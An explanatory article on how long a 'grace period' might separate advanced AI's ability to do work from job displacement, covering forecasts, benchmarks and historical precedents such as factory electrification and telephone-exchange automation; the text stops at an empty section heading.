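# How long a grace period would precede economic displacement by advanced AI

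## What a grace period is and how its length is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) may become able to do most of the work that people now do for pay. If that happens, jobs and wages could fall within a year or two, or only after several decades. A grace period is the time between AI becoming able to do a body of work and a stated amount of displacement from that work. Displacement means a fall in employment, hours or pay because AI does work that people did. These three can change separately (a firm may keep all its staff and cut their hours), so anyone making a claim about displacement needs to say which one they mean.

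The length matters because governments work slowly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, notes in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) that many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which were overwhelmed by claims during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency extensions. The company also proposes investment accounts for every American, but concedes that these would have to start before any disruption is visible because they need years to grow. It describes its overall aim as "to buy time". A grace period of two years would probably allow for emergency payments and little else, while one of twenty could be long enough to redesign a tax system. The usable part of any grace period is shorter than its full length, because it begins only after a government has noticed the problem, passed a law and put it into effect.

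### Where the clock starts

The natural start of a grace period is the feasibility date, when an AI system can first do a given body of work to the required standard. When that work is essentially all the cognitive work people do, the feasibility date is the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives.

The feasibility date depends heavily on the required standard. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) collected thousands of workers' evaluations on realistic work tasks and found AI improving broadly, on short and long tasks alike, with no sudden jump at a particular task length. If AI improves this gradually, there is no single day when it becomes able to do a task. A marketing department that is content with a usable first draft reaches its feasibility date early, while a hospital that tolerates almost no errors waits much longer. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review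 of the field for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes the same researchers as expecting near-perfect performance to arrive considerably later than 2029.

An employer has little reason to switch to AI at the feasibility date if the AI costs more than the employee, so some definitions include the price. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A grace period measured from that point will usually be shorter than one measured from the feasibility date, because firms already have a motive to switch.

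A third possible start is the day the public notices, since legislators seldom act on a problem their voters have not heard of. But that day could equally mark the end of the period. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on the American electorate, describes a "potentially narrow window" for planning that would close once job loss becomes a populist issue, and predicts the real backlash only if and when job losses pick up.

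### Where it stops

The earliest endpoint used for a grace period is a decline in one occupation, or in part of one. The Digital Economist's *The First-Rung Problem* (2026) describes entry-level hiring collapsing before mass layoffs begin and before headline unemployment rises. By this measure, the grace period could end while national figures still look normal.

If national unemployment marks the end of the grace period, the end comes later. Anthropic ties its policy proposals to three levels of unemployment: about 5%, with heavy underlying turnover; about 10%, comparable to a bad recession; and a rate above historical peaks. The unemployment rate is a practical measure because statistical agencies publish it regularly and most people understand it. But it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and people who keep their jobs at lower pay, and Anthropic also recommends watching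 labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income.

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. Of the events commonly used to mark the end of a grace period, a permanent fall in the labour share comes latest and is the hardest to date. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles, from an enduring restructuring, in which demand for human labour stays lower. The statistics might look much the same in both cases for the first year or two, so an observer could confirm that the grace period had ended only some time afterwards.

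The length of time between these ends is uncertain. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical model of firms that mix human and machine workers, contains one case in which machines replace people gradually as AI improves and another in which they replace them suddenly. An economy could pass through both, with unemployment rising slowly for a while and then spiking. Under gradual replacement, many years might pass between the first occupation shrinking and mass unemployment. A spike would shorten that time, and a government that had used the slow phase to predict the rest would have overestimated how long it had left.

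### An invented example

In a hypothetical occupation, AI can do the work to the required standard in 2028 but costs more than human workers. In 2030, its price drops below their wage. Employment in the occupation is down 10% by 2033 and 50% by 2040, entirely because of AI.

| The clock starts when | Employment is down 10% (2033) | Employment is down 50% (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work (2028) | 5 years | 12 years |
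| AI undercuts the wage (2030) | 3 years | 10 years |

Two people who agree on every fact about this occupation may still report different grace periods, one of three years and the other of twelve. Five years is the answer for a reader who wants to know how long people kept the work after AI could first do it, and who counts a 10% fall as the start of displacement.

The gap between when AI can do a task and when it becomes cheaper than a worker need not be two years outside this example. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) illustrates why with a model in which the share of tasks AI could do rises with its capability *A* as 1 − e^(−β*A*), and the cost of replacing a unit of labour falls as *m*₀e^(−γ*A*). Here *m*₀ is the initial cost, β sets how quickly tasks become feasible, and γ sets how quickly the cost falls. The cost equals the wage *w* when *m*₀e^(−γ*A*) = *w*, and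 at that point the share of tasks AI could do is 1 − (*w*/*m*₀)^(β/γ).

Suppose AI initially costs ten times the human wage. If β, the rate at which tasks become feasible for AI, equals γ, the rate at which its price falls, AI can do 90% of tasks by the time it is competitive on price. There is then a long period in which AI could do the work but people are still cheaper. If β is only a tenth of γ, AI can do about 21% of tasks by that time, and most tasks become feasible only after the price has fallen. A grace period counted from feasibility would then lack the early years in which AI's higher price protects workers.

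Song also distinguishes the date when near-complete replacement becomes technically possible from the date when firms have carried it out. Most of his paper is about profits and rests on the strict assumption that only human labour creates new value, which few mainstream economists accept, but the distinction between the two dates does not depend on that assumption.

### Tasks, jobs and workers

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and AI can take over some of them without removing a single job. The first step, from being able to do a task to actually doing it, already loses a good deal. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) expresses the effective rate of automation as the share of tasks that AI is technically able to do, multiplied by a fraction below one for adoption. Checking the output, liability for mistakes and the labour of connecting AI to existing systems all hold that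 fraction down. If AI could do 60% of the tasks in an office and the fraction stood at a quarter, it would in practice be doing 15% of them. (The numbers are for illustration.)

What happens to jobs then depends on how closely their tasks are connected and on demand. Tawil describes a portfolio manager whose email and spreadsheet drafting are easy to automate, while client relationships and investment judgements are not. That job probably survives in an altered form. He contrasts it with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Productivity per worker rises, but three jobs are lost because shoppers do not buy four times as many groceries. If lower prices bring in many more customers, an employer may keep everyone and move them to other tasks.

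Worker displacement is a separate question because it concerns what happens to particular people. a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, from the newsletter of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, claims that spreadsheets cost the United States about 1 million bookkeeping jobs and added about 1.5 million financial analysts. If those figures are right, the net gain was about half a million jobs, but they don't show how many bookkeepers became analysts. Tawil cites research finding that telephone operators displaced in the 1930s and manufacturing workers displaced by Chinese competition struggled to find new work and fared worse afterwards. An occupation can also shrink without layoffs if employers stop replacing workers who retire. The people displaced are then those who would have entered the occupation, and they don't appear in layoff counts.

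### Timelines and takeoff

A grace period is the time between the arrival of an AI capability and its effect on work. Its length is easy to confuse with AI timelines and takeoff speed, but neither determines it. An AI timeline is a forecast of when a capability will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast capability grows after AI reaches roughly human level. On the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, a fast takeoff to systems far beyond human ability takes minutes to days, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

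*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three stages. First, a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Next, products and workflows come to include it. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right, and the grace period would then be at least fifteen years. RAND defines AGI as performing most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a looser standard than "essentially all cognitive work". A looser definition lengthens the measured grace period by moving the feasibility date earlier, without changing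 what happens to jobs.

The gap between two forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers can be mistaken for a very long grace period. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked in two ways when machines would outperform people. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. Both dates are about feasibility. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count an occupation as automatable once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply, and added: "Think feasibility, not adoption". The gap of about 70 years mostly reflects how people respond to different phrasings. A summary by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted and people checked, contradicts the survey's wording by describing the later date as requiring economic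 deployment as well as capability.

A late arrival can come with a short grace period. Suppose AI able to do all office work appears only in 2045, but is cheap from the first day and can install itself in a firm's systems and learn its habits. Employers might replace much of their staff within two years. A weaker and more expensive system arriving in 2028 might take fifteen years to do the same, because people would have to rebuild each workplace around it. Takeoff speed also does not determine the length of the grace period. Capability might advance quickly inside laboratories while the diffusion lag, the time between the feasibility date and widespread use by firms, stays long. Outsiders would then see little until companies chose to release what they had.

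### Three camps, or three stages

Tawil sorts the prominent views on AI and jobs into three loose camps. The *alarmed* expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. He places the AI company heads Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) in this camp, along with the economist Anton Korinek. Amodei puts the figure at half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The *patient* expect AI to displace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or longer. Their best-known members are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

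The *excited* expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. Some, such as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, trust markets to do this on their own. Others, including the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, think it is possible if institutions steer AI towards helping workers. Autor calls his version "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

The camps disagree about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and spread through firms, and about how many new jobs it will create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces many of the disagreements among economists to whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people.

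Tawil's timescales run from the present, not from a feasibility date, so they do not translate directly into grace periods. The patient doubt that AI will manage long, complex tasks at human level for at least a decade, doubt its reliability, and expect firms to reorganise slowly. The first two arguments push back the feasibility date, and only the third lengthens the grace period, so a person persuaded by the first two alone could consistently expect a short grace period that starts late. The excited can accept that particular occupations will shrink soon and still deny that national employment will ever fall. On that view, the grace period would end for those occupations but never for the economy as a whole.

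In *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, Deric Cheng and Jacob Schaal (2026) reduce the debate to two camps, "normal technology" and "great displacer". They think the disagreement is partly mistaken because the camps describe successive stages of one transition. In the near term, AI looks like a faster version of earlier automation, with job losses concentrated in certain occupations and other jobs for workers to move into. In the medium term, it completes whole workflows, and its effect on employment, delayed until then, accelerates. In the long term, few bottlenecks remain and labour may no longer be a dependable source of income. The stages overlap, so one sector may be well into the second while another has barely begun the first.

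Tawil also allows for a sequence. Slow adoption might prove the patient right at first, but if a research breakthrough then removed the obstacles, either the fears of the alarmed or the hopes of the excited could abruptly come true. Cheng and Schaal are more confident, calling the near-term stage seemingly inevitable and finding it hard to conceive of a long run without a massive restructuring of the economy. They state this more as a conviction than an argument, and they attach no years to the boundaries between stages. If they are right about the order, both camps would predict a calm first stage, so several quiet years in the employment figures would be poor evidence that the patient were right.

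## The argument that displacement would follow capability within a few years

People who expect a short grace period tend to share one argument, which Tawil divides into premises about capability, adoption and new jobs. With the timescale that most of its supporters have in mind, it runs as follows:

1. AI will soon be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions (the capability premise).
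2. Employers will prefer AI to people and will quickly lay off large numbers of workers (the adoption premise).
3. New jobs will not absorb the people who lose their old ones (the new-jobs premise).

Therefore employment falls heavily within a few years of AI becoming capable.

As Tawil words the capability premise, it could take up to a decade to come true. Most of the shorter forecasts come from people who work at AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that two Anthropic researchers expected widespread automation of white-collar work within a few years. They also foresaw a "pretty terrible decade" for people, because robotics would lag.

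Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on an interview with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, gives the fullest account of the adoption premise. It describes companies that first stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with AI. Amodei accepts that large firms move cautiously but, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, argues that startups will either help slow firms use AI or replace them. If startups replaced them, jobs would disappear with those firms, even if the firms never chose to automate.

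Amodei also holds the new-jobs premise, and Tawil quotes him as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. He reasons that people kept their jobs alongside earlier machines by doing what the machines couldn't, such as loading them, supervising them and dealing with exceptions, whereas AI developers can find where their models fail and train them on those failures. Early image models drew hands badly, and many people thought this limitation was permanent until developers fixed it with targeted training. Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, gave a starker version of the argument in November 2026, speaking for himself. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns*, he describes displaced workers moving briefly into new roles and then finding almost nothing left to do.

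### The forecasts and when to judge them

Amodei first forecast in the Axios interview, published on 28 May 2025, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The unemployment forecast would take more job losses to come true. If entry-level white-collar jobs make up a tenth of all employment, losing half of them would add about five percentage points to unemployment, assuming none of those people found other work. The American rate was 4.1% when the economist Luis Garicano wrote *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* in November 2026, so it would rise to only about 9%. Reaching 20% would also require heavy job losses among experienced workers, or a recession.

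Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, restates the forecast in slightly different words. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as thinking that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", and that AI "more capable than everyone" may arrive in only one to two years. "Disrupt" is a looser word than "wipe out", since a job can change greatly without anyone losing it, although Tawil quotes Amodei using "displace".

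Few forecasts date both the start and the end of a grace period, but this one nearly does. If such AI arrived in January 2027 and the disruption of entry-level jobs was complete by January 2031 at the latest, the gap would be at most four years. It could also be zero or negative, because an AI does not have to surpass everyone before it can do a junior analyst's work. In *The adolescence of technology*, Amodei (2026) qualifies the early date, writing that powerful AI "could also be considerably further out".

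Since then he has softened his tone. At a press briefing in May 2026, described in Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026), he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% may expand to fill the whole job, making people about ten times as productive. But he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining the system could cause a "big disruption". In June, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), he said that his warnings had been meant to help policymakers prepare and that lasting unemployment remained a risk. In September, Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) reported three scenarios from Anthropic for the American job market. The loss in the headline, a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years, is large but well short of losing half of all entry-level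 posts and reaching 20% unemployment.

Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman made the forecast with the nearest deadline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. By June he said AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. The two statements are compatible if AI can automate most of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer, but the June claim about "mundane tasks" is much narrower than the February claim about "most, if not all, professional tasks".

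OpenAI's Sam Altman has been less specific about timing. In 2023 he said, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," but did not say when. His best-known dated claim is about capability. In 2024 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in many fields, might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Exame's *5 vezes que Sam Altman chamou atenção* (2026) also reports that in early 2025 he expected AI agents to join the workforce. In May 2026 he rejected the idea of a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He later said he had expected much faster disruption after GPT-4 and had been wrong because "the economy just has so much inertia", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. He still expects substantial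 short-term disruption to tasks and to some types of jobs, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s ‘chronic disappointment’ with MBA students*.

| Forecast | Made | Judge it by |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: AI fully automates most computer-based professional tasks | February 2026 | February to August 2027 |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2030 |
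| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | January 2026 | January 2031 |
| Altman: superintelligence within "a few thousand days" | 2024 | About 2030 to 2033, if "a few" means two or three |

None of these deadlines has passed, so stable employment figures in 2026 do not refute the forecasts. Even so, Altman changed his mind about how fast the economy adopts AI, and Amodei became more open to the idea that work expands, though neither gave up the premise about capability. Commercial motives could partly explain these shifts, since a company can use alarming forecasts to advertise its product's power but benefits from reassuring ones when it is preparing to sell shares. Lichtenberg allows that Amodei may have changed his view or may have wanted to avoid the political damage of talking about a "bloodbath".

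### The drop-in remote worker

Fast adoption is easiest to imagine with a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can take over a computer-based job without the employer having to reorganise the work. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, popularised the phrase.

Consider an imaginary insurance company that employs a claims analyst who works from home. The company already sends her cases through a computer system, answers her questions by chat and judges her by the reports she returns. To replace her with a drop-in worker, it would:

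1. open an account for the AI and give it her logins;
2. let it read the manuals, past cases and old email threads;
3. assign it cases through the same queue, with the same manager;
4. correct its early reports, as it would a new employee's, and expect it to remember the corrections;
5. once the reports were good enough, run more copies, each of which would start with everything the first had learned.

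A drop-in AI worker would take over a role that already exists, so a company would not have to redesign its claims department, for example, to use one. That would save a lot of time, because the need to reorganise held back earlier technologies. Factories had to rearrange their floors to get the most from electricity, which Tawil says took more than forty years. Most current AI tools also require some reorganisation, since someone has to decide which parts of a job to hand over, connect the tool to the company's data and train people to check its output.

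If this is right, the slow uptake of chatbots is weak evidence of how fast firms would adopt a drop-in worker, because a company that never found much use for a chatbot could still take on such a worker much as it hires people now.

However, the AI must now do the adapting that the company used to do. It has to find data scattered across old systems, pick up unwritten rules and notice when a colleague's instructions contradict the manual. This makes the drop-in worker harder to build than an AI that performs well on prepared tasks, so it becomes feasible later, but the diffusion lag after that is shorter. Someone who counts from the arrival of AI that can do the analyst's individual tasks may therefore see a grace period of several years, while someone who counts from the arrival of the drop-in worker would see hardly any.

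The argument is weakest on learning on the job (step 4). Tawil notes that current models have limited working memory and do not update themselves from a user's feedback. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this a critical bottleneck, because much of what makes an employee useful is unwritten knowledge. Liability, security and professional licences could also delay the adoption of a drop-in worker, even one that met every technical requirement.

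### How well AI does professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval is among the most direct tests of the capability premise. It has 1,320 tasks based on the most time-consuming work in 44 occupations, which were chosen from those that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. Expert graders compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and either choose the better one or call a tie.

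On a subset of 220 tasks, expert graders preferred GPT-5.4's work to a human's, or rated the two a tie, in 83% of comparisons. OpenAI released that model in March 2026 and has since released stronger ones, so the score probably understates what AI can now do. The experts preferred the human's work in about one comparison in six. The score does not measure how bad those losing answers were, because it counts a report with clumsy formatting the same as one with an invented figure, though only the second could cost a client money.

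METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before AI usually fails at it. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the AI succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI takes to do them.

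In his January essay, Amodei cited a time horizon of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Later that month, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the same model at 320 minutes, and in March METR corrected its figures for recent models downward by up to 20%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, though the trend is steep. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

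Most employers need a model to succeed more than half the time, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. METR's curve puts the odds of success on a task of length *t* at (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*k*). With *k* = 1 for simplicity, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Its 99% horizon, which requires odds of 99 to 1, is just under 10 minutes.

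The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long higher reliability would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, an AI that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time would need two doublings, or a little over eight months, to succeed 80% of the time. Reaching 99% would take between six and seven doublings, or about two years and four months. Using AI for these tasks could therefore become feasible more than two years later for a company that needs 99% reliability than for one that can accept 50%.

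That calculation may be too optimistic. It extrapolates METR's curve well beyond the success rates at which it is usually quoted, and it assumes that rare failures disappear as fast as common ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, from the patient camp, found "only modest reliability gains" from nearly two years of rapid progress in capability. They measured whether models behave consistently from one run to the next, cope with small changes and fail in predictable ways, all of which an average success rate may not reflect.

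### Whether tasks add up to jobs

The main objection to this evidence is that jobs involve more than well-specified tasks. GDPval and METR's tests give the AI a clear brief and the materials it needs. An employee often has to work out what the client wants, discover that a file is missing, and choose between two managers who both want their work done first. A single mistake can also force someone to rework an entire financial model, as Tawil points out. Even if an AI is right 99% of the time, a person may have to check all of its work.

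Scale AI's Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole projects. It uses freelance assignments that would take an Upwork freelancer several days. As of March 2026, the best AI system tested completed 4.17% of them at least as well as the human original. GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval in the same month. The tests used different systems, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Several days of work leave more room for a fatal error than GDPval's seven hours, and the Remote Labor Index counts only projects that meet the human standard from start to finish.

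Supporters of the capability premise reply that the gap is closing, and events since March have given them some support. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve, as signs that AI's success in coding might be an aberration. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported a best AI score of about 0.5%. In September it scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard setup, so ARC-AGI-3 no longer supports Tawil's point. The Remote Labor Index still does, because success on puzzles with fixed solutions doesn't show that AI can complete clients' projects, which often have no fixed solution. But the index's 4.17% figure is too old to treat as a measure of current AI.

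The objection is also weaker for the jobs in Amodei's forecast. Junior employees in finance, consulting and law spend much of their time on research, document review and routine reports. A senior colleague already specifies and checks this work, so the employer has the supervision that an unreliable AI would need. The gap between performing individual tasks and doing the whole job is much wider for an experienced manager whose day consists of handling exceptions and negotiating.

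AI might also reduce employment before it can do any whole job. In a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble, individual employees using AI matched teams without it on real product-innovation problems. An employer who sees that result could shrink the team and keep a person in charge. Hiring could therefore fall before the capability premise is true, and the premise is probably further from true than the GDPval score suggests.

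### What capability alone can settle

Even if the capability premise is true and AI can do nearly all white-collar tasks from 2028, the length of the grace period remains uncertain. Mass unemployment could arrive in 2030 if employers take two years to adopt the AI and the people they lay off find no other work, but it might never arrive if adoption takes fifteen years and new jobs appear about as fast as old ones disappear.

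The three premises are not fully independent, because a better AI is easier to install and can take over more of the new jobs. A true drop-in worker would therefore shorten the grace period, unless employers hesitated for reasons that improving the AI could not remove.

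## How long firms take to adopt a technology that already works

In most arguments for a long grace period, much of the delay comes from the diffusion lag between the feasibility date and widespread use. An insurer that wants AI to settle its claims, for example, has several things to do first:

1. Trial: it runs the AI on a sample of claims and decides whether the results are good enough.
2. Integration: it connects the AI to its customer records, payment system and security controls.
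3. Reorganisation: it decides who will check the AI's decisions, redraws people's jobs and retrains them.
4. Regulation and liability: it obtains any approval the law requires and settles who pays when the AI makes a mistake.

Some insurers will never finish adopting AI. It will spread to their share of the market only as they lose customers to faster rivals, which can take much longer than all the other steps combined.

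Better AI would shorten some of these delays more than others. Integration is mostly computer work, so a capable AI could do a lot of it. An AI could also work through thousands of old claims overnight, although a careful insurer might still wait to see how many of the AI's new decisions ended up in court. A drop-in remote worker would avoid most of the reorganisation. Any other AI could draft a reorganisation plan, but managers, staff and perhaps a union would still have to agree to it. Regulators and courts would still set their own timetables. Competition could move faster if AI let a new insurer open with a tenth of the usual staff, but customers would still have to trust the insurer and wait for their current policies to run out.

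Speeding up one step may also do little for the total. Suppose the trial takes 6 months, integration 12 and reorganisation 24, one after another, while a regulator spends 30 months on an application that the insurer filed on the first day. The insurer starts using the AI after 42 months. If better AI cuts integration to 2 months and reorganisation to 12, the insurer is ready after 20 months but has to wait until month 30 for approval. The AI has removed 22 months of work, and the delay has fallen by only 12. (The numbers are for illustration.)

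### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also took a long time to have large effects.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a technology, its application in useful products, and its diffusion among users. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is application, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In slides for the paper, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. With AI coding tools, early adoption means individuals making simple apps for themselves. Adaptation comes when people change their habits around the technology, and his example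 is extreme personalisation.

Model development, product development and adoption move at different speeds because different things limit them. A laboratory can release a better model every few months. Turning it into a dependable product takes longer, and organisations change only as fast as people learn new habits and rewrite their rules. Releasing models more often therefore won't necessarily make law firms adopt them sooner.

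Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes can kill people. Their example is a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that someone had already noticed. Hospitals find errors like this by using a tool on real patients and waiting for the results.

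The argument is much weaker for junior office work, where a manager usually checks the output and a mistake takes an afternoon to fix. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI will spread slowly in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Both sides could be right about different occupations, since the grace period could last decades for anaesthetists and a few years for people who write product descriptions.

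In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to another common objection, that people took up chatbots extraordinarily quickly, by arguing that people can get access to a tool instantly and still take a long time to build it into their work. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, but they thought anyone persuaded by this had probably misunderstood them, since their thesis does not depend on any one model being weak. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute it. The most important evidence is about firms, because it would seriously weaken the thesis if many of them reorganised around AI within a few years.

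### Electric factories

Electricity is the most famous precedent for slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article about David's work, only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. By David's account, electric motors did not supply more than half of that power until around the early 1920s, when electricity also began to raise manufacturing productivity noticeably.

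The delay in electrifying factories came largely from their buildings. As History News Network describes, a steam-powered factory stacked its floors around one engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. An owner could replace the engine with one large electric motor and keep the belts, but this gained little. Giving each machine its own motor gained more, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often on a single floor. That usually meant building a new factory, and it rarely paid to tear down an old one that still worked.

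A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged office is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. But the company can reorganise its work without waiting for its building to wear out. We cannot infer from electrification how long reorganisation alone would have taken, because factory owners changed the building and the work together.

### Telephone exchanges

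The automation of American telephone exchanges is a closer match, since the machine replaced people at one well-defined task. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls by turning a dial. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was rich, made its own equipment and knew the technology well, yet it took decades to finish automating.

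| Year | What happened | Years since 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invents a mechanical switch | – |
| 1902 | AT&T begins experiments | – |
| 1917 | AT&T's engineers recommend the technology for large cities | 0 |
| 1919 | First AT&T dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia | 2 |
| 1930 | 32% of the company's telephones use dial | 13 |
| 1940 | 60% use dial | 23 |
| 1978 | The last exchange converts, on Santa Catalina Island | 61 |

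Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, count about 90 years from the invention of mechanical telephone switching to its complete adoption. AT&T's early trials failed, and mechanical switching matched operators on speed and errors only in about 1917, so the first 28 of those years came before the technology was feasible for AT&T. The diffusion lag was therefore 23 years if "widespread" means 60% of telephones, and 61 years if it means all of them.

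Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the early delay to how many other activities depended on telephone operators. Operators timed calls for billing, helped people who didn't know a number and dealt with emergencies. Replacing them required new handsets, directories, billing methods and maintenance staff, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. The company also had to change how telephone numbers were written. Callers had been asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until the company printed letters beside the digits.

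The later delay was mostly due to cost. A network with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections, so manual switching became very expensive in big cities. In small towns a few operators could handle the calls, so AT&T had little to gain from replacing them until the equipment improved or the town grew.

AEI's *To understand AI adoption, focus on the interdependencies* applies the same lesson to AI. A firm should adopt a technology when the gains exceed the costs, but both depend on how the technology fits into the rest of the firm. A task that looks easy to automate on its own may be one that a dozen other people rely on.

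National figures also hide how sudden the change was locally. Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, but the switch itself took a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities before and after the switch and found that the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924 and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939, so operators in Lowell kept their trade about fifteen years longer, for reasons unrelated to what the machine could do.

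Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow individual operators from one census to the next. Ten years later, women from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those from cities that had not, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Former operators from the cities that had switched who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A government survey from the time found that 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had jobs a year later, but many of those 51 had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

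The next cohort of young women did better. Operator jobs disappeared for about 0.7% of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired, but the group's employment rate hardly changed. More of them became secretaries and restaurant workers instead, which made up for nearly nine-tenths of the lost operator jobs.

This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The estimated change in employment was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the data do not firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found signs that losses outweighed new work in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand. Operators made up only about 2% of the female workforce in 1920. If AI took over a large share of office work at once, many more displaced workers would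 be competing for jobs, and AI might be able to do some of those jobs too.

### Whether AI will spread faster

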